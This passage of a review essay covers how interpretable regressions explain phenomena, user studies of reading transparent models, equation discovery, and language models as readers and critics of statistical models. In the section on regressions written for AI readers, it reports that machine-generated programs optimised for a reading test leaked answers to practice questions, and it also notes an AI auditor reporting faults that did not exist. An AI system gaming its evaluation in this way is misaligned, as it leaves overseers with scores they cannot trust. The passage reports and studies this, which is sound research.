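The drug might do this entirely by relaxing blood vessels, or relaxing the vessels might account for one point and making the kidneys remove more salt might account for the other two. The formula would be the same in both cases, and a randomised trial at every dose would confirm it. The formula is readable, exact and causal, but it does not show how the drug works.

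This example suggests a limit to Oh and Jin's argument. For an interventionist, the formula explains why a patient's pressure fell, because it correctly gives what the pressure would have been at another dose. Two models that give the same output for every input, including inputs that someone sets deliberately, imply the same effects of changing those inputs, but they can still describe different mechanisms. The argument that perfect agreement leaves structure open is therefore strongest when structure means mechanism. If structure means cause and effect, the argument works only when the agreement is limited to passive observations.

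One could instead build causal knowledge into the model, as Zapata Gonzalez did with a causal graph. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world, but reply that the causal structure came from the modeller's assumption, not from the model's accuracy. The assumption may also be incomplete, since a graph can specify which variables affect which others without specifying how.

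The reply is correct, but such a model can still teach people something new. In the drug trial, randomisation justifies the assumption that nothing else differs systematically between the dose groups, and the −3, which nobody assumed, comes from the data. A regression can therefore measure an effect when other evidence supports its structure, even though it cannot establish that structure by predicting well.

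### Link uncertainty and opacity

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, prevents understanding more than opacity does. If she is right, a black box might be less of an obstacle to science than it seems.

Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. There are two types of coin, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. Even with this low threshold, the board is segregated after enough moves. This is a *how-possibly explanation* of segregation in cities, because it shows that mild individual preferences could produce it without institutional racism. A *how-actually explanation* would also need evidence that such preferences drove real people's moves. Limited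 evidence of this arrived only many years later. Reading Schelling's rule more closely could not have supplied it, because the rule was already completely transparent.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

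Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which would make test frequency a poor clue. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease.

The third model predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each man, it had an AUROC of 0.91. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming. Sullivan concludes that it provides no understanding of how sexual orientation develops, despite its accuracy.

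The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity does not matter. People discovered the grooming problem by learning something about which features the network used. Without any knowledge of its workings, they would have found it much harder to judge the link. Sullivan allows for this by requiring some high-level knowledge of how a model works, which she thinks indirect tests can provide. A readable regression makes that knowledge easier to get and more certain.

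Räz notes that he and Beisbart, both philosophers, have challenged Sullivan's view. According to Oh and Jin, the two hold that a how-actually explanation identifies the real mechanism, while a how-possibly explanation gives at most a weaker kind of understanding, of how things in a domain are connected but not why. By this stricter standard, showing that diseases can be predicted from medical records falls well short of explaining the diseases.

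According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), full understanding requires a person to have an explanation that is correct in its central respects, accept it with good reason, and be able to reason with it. For example, they should be able to work out what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different. On this account, an explanation is an argument that contains something explanatory, such as a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern, and no irrelevant information.

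Beisbart shows that any fitted model provides an argument of a basic kind:

1. The inputs have certain values.
2. The outcome depends on the inputs in the way that the fitted function specifies.
3. Therefore the outcome has a certain value.

When the model is a neural network, scientists usually cannot tell whether the second premise contains anything explanatory. If they use a regression instead, they can write the premise out in full and reason with it. Transparency therefore helps them meet some of Beisbart's conditions, but it does not make the premise explanatory. For example, a bell curve has only two parameters, an average and a spread, so it is about as transparent as a model can be. Yet Beisbart points out that fitting one to people's heights does not explain why heights are distributed that way.

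Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation. If we replace one law in a derivation with ten laws that jointly imply it, the conclusion still follows. By this reasoning, the size of the readmission model does not disqualify it as an explanation. However, irrelevant coefficients would be a problem under Beisbart's conditions, and a model built to predict well from hospital billing data may contain many.

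### Equations found by regression

Physicists have often managed to describe nature with short equations, so one might hope that a short equation fitted to data would also explain it. A popular method for finding such equations is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), published in 2016. It is a regression whose inputs are mathematical terms. Suppose that biologists measure the size, x, of a bacterial colony over time. They estimate how fast it is growing at each moment, choose a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, x² and x³, and regress the growth rate on them. The first fit might be

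growth rate = 0.01 + 1.96x − 0.97x² − 0.01x³

They then delete the terms with coefficients close to zero and fit the rest again, repeating this until no more terms drop out:

growth rate = 2x − x²

Growth now stops when x reaches 2. A biologist would recognise this as a colony that grows in proportion to its size until crowding slows it down. But the method can find only terms that someone put in the library. Which coefficients count as "close to zero" also depends on the units, and related terms such as x and x² can make the coefficients unstable.

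Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers in this field tend to confuse a short formula with an understood one. They classify 16 papers by what each treats as interpretability. All 16 include sparsity, meaning a compact formula made of familiar functions. Eight include transparency, meaning that it is easy to see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two include mechanism, which requires the terms to have a known physical meaning.

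Their first thought experiment is about a beam that is fixed at one end and bends by a distance u when a force F pushes the other:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the beam bends by 10 units under a force of 10, and not at all under a force of 20. An engineer would immediately distrust the formula at large forces, and would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way. If F is instead the hours that a student spends preparing for an exam, and u the student's result relative to the average, the formula is just as short, but nobody can say what the two terms represent, or whether the decline after ten hours reflects exhaustion or a poor fit. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a forum post, likewise points out that replacing the labels in a causal model with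 random strings makes it look much less interpretable, even though its mathematics is unchanged.

If the library contains only terms with a known physical interpretation, every term in the fitted equation will have a physical meaning. The regression can then show which known mechanisms are at work, but it cannot find a new kind of mechanism. Rowan and Doostan imagine a broader library that produces an accurate equation for the concentration of a substance in a fluid. Three terms describe familiar processes: the flow carries the substance along, the substance spreads out, and it reacts chemically. A fourth term multiplies the concentration by how steeply it changes in space, and has no recognised physical meaning. This term is as short as the others, but that does not make it easier to interpret.

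They therefore define a learned model as interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model that does. The definition does not require sparsity. A neural network that gives the energy stored in stretched rubber would qualify, because physicists know what that energy is and how it fits into the theory.

The second half of this definition is lenient, since knowing what a quantity represents does not explain why a material has that much of it. The first half is very hard to meet outside physics. Medicine has few basic principles from which to derive a patient's risk of returning to hospital, so hardly any clinical regression would qualify. An interventionist could still accept some clinical regressions as explanations if trials confirmed their coefficients.

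### Kepler's exponent

Papers on equation discovery often cite Johannes Kepler as their model. Rowan and Doostan think that his case supports the opposite conclusion. Kepler's third law, from 1619, relates the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun to the size of its orbit. In modern notation it is a regression with one coefficient:

log(period) = 1.5 × log(distance)

Here the period is in years, and the distance is a multiple of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the formula correctly predicts that its year lasts about 1.524^1.5 = 1.88 Earth years. The formula is short, accurate and easy to apply to a new planet. But Kepler did not know why it held, and he did not have the modern concept of gravitational force.

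About 70 years later, Isaac Newton derived the law. For a circular orbit, the Sun's gravity must equal the force needed to keep the planet moving in a circle:

GMm / r² = m × 4π²r / T²

G is the gravitational constant, M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, r is the distance and T is the period. Rearranging gives

T² = (4π² / GM) × r³

We can learn things from this derivation that we could not learn from a closer fit to the planets. The planet's mass cancels out, so a heavy planet and a light one at the same distance take equally long to orbit. The constant depends on the mass at the centre, so Jupiter's moons should follow the same rule with a different constant. The 1.5 comes from how gravity weakens with distance. If gravity weakened as 1/rⁿ, the exponent would be (n + 1)/2, which equals 1.5 only when n is 2. Kepler's coefficient was therefore evidence about gravity, but only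 for someone who already had a theory of how forces produce motion.

The same is true of a modern rediscovery that Beisbart discusses. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on the orbits of the solar system and used symbolic regression to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result was still an achievement, because the network had to fit many forces acting at once, but it does not show that a regression could have found the explanation without Newton's framework.

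Rowan and Doostan nevertheless see a use for short formulas that nobody yet understands, because a later theory might imply such a formula exactly, as Newton's did. Hardly anyone expects to derive the thousands of weights in a neural network. The explanation for a short formula may take a long time to find and may be much more complicated than the formula itself. Scientists knew the simple equations for ideal gases for decades before they could explain them by the behaviour of molecules. Rowan and Doostan doubt that brevity helps much with purely empirical relations, such as how a particular material responds to force, because nobody expects to derive them.

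They accept the awkward consequence that Newton's own laws were not interpretable under their definition, because there was nothing more basic to derive them from. Christiaan Huygens called gravitational attraction "absurd", and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to make sense of it with a fluid-like aether. The lack of a more basic law is less troubling on the unification account, in which basic laws explain other things by bringing them together and need no explanation themselves.

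Gambhir and colleagues would instead call Kepler's law highly interpretable in 1619, because its form was simple, but not yet explainable. Their current example is the density of dark matter in a halo (the cloud of dark matter around a galaxy). Researchers describe how this density falls with distance from the centre using simple formulas with a few adjustable numbers. They know how each number changes the curve, but not why the curve has that shape. What Rowan and Doostan call interpretability is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability. Gambhir and colleagues' terms are more useful for judging regressions, because they let someone call a formula interpretable without implying that anyone understands the phenomenon.

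Gambhir and colleagues define explainability as a connection to existing knowledge, but such a connection doesn't establish truth. A coefficient can fit accepted theory and still be false, or be correct without connecting to anything known, as Kepler's was. They hold that a genuine discovery must be both interpretable and explainable. By that standard, Kepler had found an important regularity, but the discovery was complete only when Newton connected it to a theory.

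### Where the accounts agree and disagree

Beisbart deliberately chose conditions compatible with most accounts of explanation. For a regression, they require a coefficient to be at least approximately right about the phenomenon, to be relevant to the outcome, and to express more than a good fit. People also need evidence that it expresses more than a good fit, and a list of coefficients does not contain that evidence.

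The accounts disagree about what else a formula needs in order to explain a phenomenon, and therefore about which formulas do so. The table applies the accounts to three questions: why a short-stay patient returned, why a patient's blood pressure fell in the imaginary drug trial, and why Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun. It uses Kepler's law as it stood in 1619.

| Account | Short-stay coefficient | Drug formula after a trial | Kepler's third law |
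|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from laws | Only if a local regularity can be a law and the return was probable | Only if a local regularity can be a law | Yes |
| Statistical relevance | Only if no relevant factor is missing | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention | Unknown without further evidence | Yes | Yes, though Kepler could not test it |
| Mechanism | No | No | No |
| Unification | No | No | Partly, as one rule covers all the planets |

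The intervention entry for Kepler applies to satellites, even though nobody can move Mars. Engineers choose a satellite's orbit, and its period varies as the same 1.5 power of distance.

Philosophers who agree that explanations describe mechanisms still disagree about how much detail to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carl Craver regards Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as only a "mechanism sketch". The model included channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Michael Strevens thinks that a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference to the event. In his view, an explanation of why a window broke should omit details that affected only the pattern of the cracks.

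How much detail is useful also depends on the task. A doctor choosing a dose for patients like those in the drug trial needs only the −3. For a patient whose kidneys have failed, the doctor needs to know how the drug works. If it acts entirely on the blood vessels, it should still lower pressure by about three points per milligram. If two of those points come from its effect on the kidneys, it may lower pressure by only one.

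## How well people understand and check transparent models

A doctor who uses the −3 to choose a dose has to read it correctly and notice when it does not apply to a patient. Researchers can test both abilities by giving people a transparent model and recording what they do with it. Some experiments used doctors or data scientists, but others used members of the public, whose results may not carry over to experts.

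### Apartment prices with visible or hidden coefficients

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 American online workers to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear regression. One version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. For each version, some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. A fifth group had no model. The team chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

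After ten practice apartments, participants judged 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The version of the paper published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
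|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the coefficients of the two-input model reduced people's error in guessing its predictions by about a third. Seeing the coefficients did not help with the eight-input model, and the people who saw all eight guessed worst of any group.

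Understanding the model better did not lead to better estimates. People who saw their model's two coefficients reported slightly more confidence in it than people whose model had eight hidden coefficients, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. All four groups with a model were about equally accurate. They did much better than people without a model, but worse than if they had copied the model's predictions. When the team repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, the difference in confidence was no longer significant, but the other results were much the same.

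A third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured more directly how far people moved towards the model. They estimated each price before and after seeing its prediction, and the team calculated

weight of advice = change in estimate / gap between first estimate and prediction

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes their estimate to $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weights for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model did not differ significantly. Relabelling the hidden model as a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

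### Missing a large mistake

The last two apartments in each experiment tested whether people would notice when the model was wrong. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the coefficient of "$350,000 per bathroom" had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see the coefficients. They also made larger errors on the other, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model did best on that apartment.

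Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes for the disadvantage of visible coefficients. The extra numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment, or people who had just worked out the model's high prediction may have become anchored to it. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw a model, and the disadvantage disappeared, which fits both causes.

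In a fourth experiment, 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction first. People who saw the coefficients still stayed closer to the inflated prices, so the guessing step cannot fully explain the result. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the coefficients distracted people, although the team did not measure attention directly.

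These results are a problem for Rudin's argument that judges need to know what a score includes before they can adjust it. People who saw the two-input formula knew that it ignored the number of bedrooms, which was on the screen, but they adjusted less than people who could not see the formula.

The researchers themselves had noticed the large coefficient for bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Coefficients may therefore be more useful for finding a model's faults than for deciding a series of cases.

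All this evidence comes from lay people and one small linear model. A professional valuer might notice the three bathrooms whatever else was on the screen. The eight-input model also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because that total overlaps with the bedroom and bathroom counts. Participants may have taken this for an error and trusted the model less.

### Doctors and data scientists as readers

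Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested 12 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of a German university hospital. The model predicted deaths in intensive care using curves for single inputs and heatmaps for pairs of inputs. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined four curves and four heatmaps. The researchers had chosen half of these because they disagreed with medical knowledge, and the other half agreed with it.

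The doctors judged whether statements were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 per minute went with a lower risk of death than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 66% of the answers, since 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83. They typically rated their own understanding as "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, although they got about one answer in six wrong.

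The doctors also had to decide which curves and heatmaps should stay in the model, and they disagreed. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected this because the question leaves much room for interpretation. But expert criticism depends on such decisions, and two doctors can read the same curve correctly and still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

The researchers had also simplified the model for its readers, using 34 inputs instead of the 714 in an earlier version, and 34 of the 561 possible heatmaps. This reduced the AUROC only slightly, from 0.872 to 0.850. The study is good evidence that doctors can mostly read a model prepared this way. It didn't compare the model with a black box, so it can't show whether reading the model would improve their decisions.

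Expertise in machine learning does not guarantee accurate reading either. In the bike-rental test from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the 25 volunteers answered 54% of questions correctly with separate curves and 34% with heatmaps. The 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning answered 65% and 31% correctly, so even they got about a third of the questions wrong with the better display. The test did not vary the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference between them.

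Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools, one that fits additive models, which people are meant to read directly, and one that computes SHAP values. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), the data scientists often misused the tools and trusted their output too much. Technical training was therefore not enough to prevent misreading.

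Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning at 20 companies. They report that making sense of a model is often a group activity. Some people build the model, others look for ways it fails, and others use it, and they compare their understanding as they go. The apartment experiments tested people one at a time, so they cannot show whether a team would have caught the bathroom problem.

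### Curves that take more effort to read

Additive models differ in how hard their curves are to follow. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why. They fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets and selected 144 of the resulting plots. They removed the labels so that only the shapes could matter, then asked 57 online participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how much mental effort plots required.

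The best predictor of a plot's average rating was its number of kinks, the points where a curve switches between rising and falling. A straight-line formula based on that number explained 86.4% of the variation in these averages between plots. Each average combined ratings from at least 12 people, which evens out individual differences, so the formula would predict one person's rating less well.

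A modeller can use this result to compare curves without recruiting volunteers, but a curve with fewer kinks is not always better. In the intensive care data discussed earlier, the spline model smoothed away the drop in risk that filled-in values had caused. Its curve was presumably easier to read, but a doctor looking at it would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the data.

Kruschel and colleagues measured effort, but a plot that feels easy to read can still mislead. They also excluded 26 of 83 recruits for failing to answer all five questions in a basic test on line charts, so their participants were better at reading graphs than the full group of recruits. The result probably applies to experts to some extent, since Hegselmann and colleagues also found that complex shapes made curves harder for doctors to interpret.

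### A regression with 10,000 coefficients

A model's size is a more serious obstacle to understanding it than its shape. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's prediction, and then how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose. A linear regression needs one multiplication and one addition for each input, so a model with two inputs needs 4 operations, one with eight needs 16, and one with 10,000 needs 20,000.

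A computer can add up the terms of a regression model with many inputs, but the coefficients may still explain very little. Suppose that each of 10,000 inputs raises or lowers a patient's log hazard by 0.01, at random. The total typically differs from zero by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The patient's hazard might therefore be 2.7 times the baseline, although each input changes it by only about 1%. Someone who asks why the risk is so high could get an exact list of all 10,000 contributions and still find no reason in it.

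In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test that accounts for this problem. They define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. The explanation must describe the model accurately, in terms the audience understands, and serve the purpose.

To build one, they divide the model's calculation into parts and attach a claim and some evidence to each. For example, part of a model might compute β(age − 50)², where β is positive. The claim could be that this part adds least to the risk at age 50. The evidence is that the slope, 2β(age − 50), is zero at 50, negative before and positive after. A patient can understand the claim without following the evidence, which a statistician can check.

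The explanation must also state how the parts combine. Someone who knows what a model does with age and what it does with blood pressure still doesn't know whether it adds the two effects or multiplies them. Saying that the factors add up may be enough for a model with five inputs. It is just as true of an additive model with 10,000 inputs, but it explains almost nothing about why that model makes its predictions.

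Merry and colleagues suggest explaining a model through meaningful groups of inputs. Age, sex and ethnicity might form a demographic risk, and blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose a cardiovascular one. A reader could then follow a few group totals instead of thousands of coefficients. This works only if such groups exist, and they may not if a computer generated the inputs automatically. When correlated inputs have coefficients with opposite signs, no simple statement describes their group. But the total for a group of correlated inputs can be much more stable than its parts, as the blood pressure example showed.

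The large regression passes the formal part of the test, since Merry and colleagues accept that "all 10,000 inputs add up" satisfies their conditions for a well-formed explanation. That explanation fails because hardly anyone would learn anything from it, which the formal conditions can't measure. The conditions set no limit on size, and the model's makers are responsible for producing an explanation that the audience accepts. The criterion is still useful because if someone says that a large regression, such as the readmission model with its 3,143 inputs, is interpretable, critics can ask how its parts form an understandable whole.

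Their worked example is a much smaller model, a survival regression with 12 inputs and three interactions. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it to estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The explanation has one claim for each input, such as that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. Four more claims combine the inputs into groups, such as demographics and treatments, and a last one combines the groups. They drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications. They wrote it for academics who know predictive models, and they count readers' acceptance of it as evidence that the method works. They report no test with doctors or patients, so it is unknown whether those audiences would understand it.

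### Regressions written for AI readers

Increasingly, the reader of a regression may not be a person. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, design regressions for AI agents that analyse data and report conclusions by themselves. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program that fits a regression and prints a description of it. The agent aimed to improve two scores. One was accuracy on 65 datasets, and the other was how many questions a language model could answer about the fitted regression after reading only the printed description. For example, the description might contain

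y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question might ask for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. Harder questions ask which input would produce a given output.

Among existing methods, ordinary linear regression was the easiest for the language model to read. The language model correctly answered 69% of a set of questions kept out of the design process. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, made the most accurate predictions of the existing methods, but the language model answered only 17% of the questions correctly when reading it. With HingeEBM, one of the new regressions, the language model answered 71% correctly, and HingeEBM's predictions were almost as accurate as TabPFN's.

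This reader also had trouble with long model descriptions. Methods whose descriptions grow with the data scored worst, and the successful new models had strict limits, such as a maximum number of inputs. These scores measure only reading. An agent that can also run code could easily compute predictions from 10,000 coefficients, but it would still need some way to summarise them for anyone else.

Singh and colleagues also gave the new regressions to four AI agents for complete analyses of 13 datasets, and a language model graded the results against analyses by human experts. Average scores rose by between 8% and 73%, with the smallest gain for the strongest agent. Recommending existing packages of interpretable models in the same way had little or no effect, so the change in instructions alone does not explain the improvement. On a mortgage dataset, where HingeEBM's printed coefficients included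 a small effect of gender, one agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10.

Optimising models for their readers' test scores led some of the generated programs to print answers to the practice questions in their descriptions. The team detected this because those programs did much worse on the held-out questions.

HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more detailed function. The printed formula is therefore only an approximation of the model. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to it, because the reader cannot tell from the formula where it differs from the model. An ordinary regression scored almost as well on the reading test, and its printed coefficients are the ones it uses, apart from rounding.

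Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read the new descriptions. If only the agent reads them, anyone who wants to object to the model has to rely on the agent's account of a formula that may be simplified.

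## How experts criticise and revise a model

An expert who understands a model must still decide whether it is wrong and what to do about it. *RefineStat* (2025) describes the cycle statisticians follow with Bayesian models, which estimate a range of plausible values for each coefficient. They specify a model, fit it, check whether it can reproduce the data, estimate how well it would predict new cases, and compare it with alternatives. When a check fails, they look for the cause, revise the model and fit it again. Readable coefficients could help an expert notice and correct a fault. The best-known example comes from pneumonia research.

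### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), this was a true pattern in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

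Neural networks were the most accurate method in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. They had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. The team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. The logistic regression model also had a negative coefficient for asthma, but anyone could see the coefficient and change it to zero or a positive number.

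Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten interactions to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but recommended investigating this before anyone changed the model's terms.

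The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When the researchers looked at the data, they found no patients in that range, apparently because whoever prepared the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

The case is good evidence that a readable model can reveal dangerous patterns and flaws in the data. The explanation for the asthma pattern is less well supported. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact, but they do not compare asthmatic patients who received intensive care with those who did not. In a later paper, Caruana and co-authors say only that researchers suspect this explanation.

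Calling the asthma term an error is also misleading. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* states that asthmatic patients do have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen if the patient went home, and the data contain little information about that. Setting the term to zero gives asthmatic patients an average risk. This is safer than a low risk, but it is a guess and probably still too low, since Caruana and colleagues believe asthmatics have a much higher risk without hospital care.

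### Checks against the data

The asthma term conflicted with medical knowledge but described the data correctly, so comparing the model with the data would not have exposed the problem. Analysts can find other faults by comparing the model's predictions with the data, though not by reading the coefficients alone.

The simplest comparison uses residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. If a linear model is adequate, a plot of the residuals against any input should show no pattern. A curve suggests that a straight line is the wrong shape. If the residuals fan out, predictions are less reliable for some cases than for others, and the usual standard errors are wrong.

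A posterior predictive check can test almost any feature of the data. The analyst draws a plausible set of coefficients from the fitted model, uses them to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The analyst then computes the feature for each simulated dataset and the real one. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the feature is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

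For example, suppose that ten patients visit a clinic this many times in a year:

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8

The ten counts have an average of 2 and a variance of 7.1, so the ratio of variance to average is 3.6. Under a Poisson model, the standard starting point for counts, the variance equals the average. In datasets of ten counts simulated from a Poisson model, the ratio mostly falls between 0.3 and 2.1, and it reaches 3.6 in well under 1% of them, so the model fails the check.

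Whether the model passes a check depends on which feature of the data is checked. It would pass a check of the average number of visits, because fitting the model makes its average match the data's. A check of the number of patients with no visits would be borderline. The model predicts 1.4 such patients on average, the data contain four, and roughly one simulated dataset in twenty has four or more.

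When counts vary more than a Poisson model assumes, the coefficients may hardly change, but their standard errors will be too small. If the variance is 3.6 times the average, the standard errors should be about 1.9 times as large (√3.6). A doctor could find every coefficient plausible and still be too confident in all of them. A common revision is to replace the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the average.

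Posterior predictive checks are somewhat lenient because analysts use the same data to fit and test the model. They also cannot detect a fault in how the data arose, such as the survivors' bias that Xia and colleagues found by thinking about the study design.

### Language models as critics

Choosing which feature to check usually takes expertise in both statistics and the subject. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) gave this task to a language model. It reads a description of the dataset and the code of the fitted model, then writes short programs that each compute one feature. Ordinary software then runs a posterior predictive check on each feature to test whether the fitted model reproduces it. With 24 independent checks at the 5% level, even a correct model would fail at least one about 71% of the time, so the software adjusts the p-values for the number of checks.

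In one experiment, simulated radon levels in houses depended on uranium and on the floor where they were measured. The initial model left out the floor, and the dataset also contained two irrelevant columns, county and soil. When a language model criticised this initial model without any tests, the revisions often added every available column. Of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, five were statistically significant, and four of those correctly identified the floor. In further simulations, CriticAL's false alarm rate closely matched the chosen significance level, and it found more real faults than standard checks of the average and variance.

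Li and colleagues also applied CriticAL to published models of real data. It found that the children's test scores analysed by Gelman and Hill were more skewed than the model's normal distribution allowed. Another language model used the criticisms to revise the published models. In 82% of cases, the revised model's estimated accuracy on new data was better by more than two standard errors. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried several revisions of each model and reported the best one.

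Later work has automated more of the cycle. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) identifies 17 properties of regression models that software can test, and tries them on 59 models. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies statistical models written by language models. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the language model, and ordinary software tests caught none of them. Language models repaired 84% of the faulty programs when given the results of posterior predictive and other statistical checks, 71% when given a review by another language model, and 46% with no feedback.

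Xu and colleagues note that such checks test predictions, not causes. The asthma term would therefore have passed an automated critic of this kind.

Language models can also look for conflicts with medical knowledge. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 read the pneumonia model's curves one at a time and pointed out surprising patterns. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested how well a newer language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finds faults when the right answers are known.

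Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. Half were interpretable (logistic regressions and additive models) and half were black boxes (boosted trees and neural networks). They then made three faulty copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an arbitrary jump in risk at some value of an input such as age. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients to the models and receive predictions. It audited each faulty copy three times and found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote to find such faults found all 24.

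Finding faults like these therefore did not require readable coefficients, which weakens the reason for rejecting the neural networks in the 1990s. However, the planted faults were large, and the people who wrote the conventional program knew what kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were tiny steps in the predictions of tree-based models. About 15% did not exist in the model. With an additive model, an expert could dismiss many of these false reports by looking at the relevant curve.

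### Ways to revise a model

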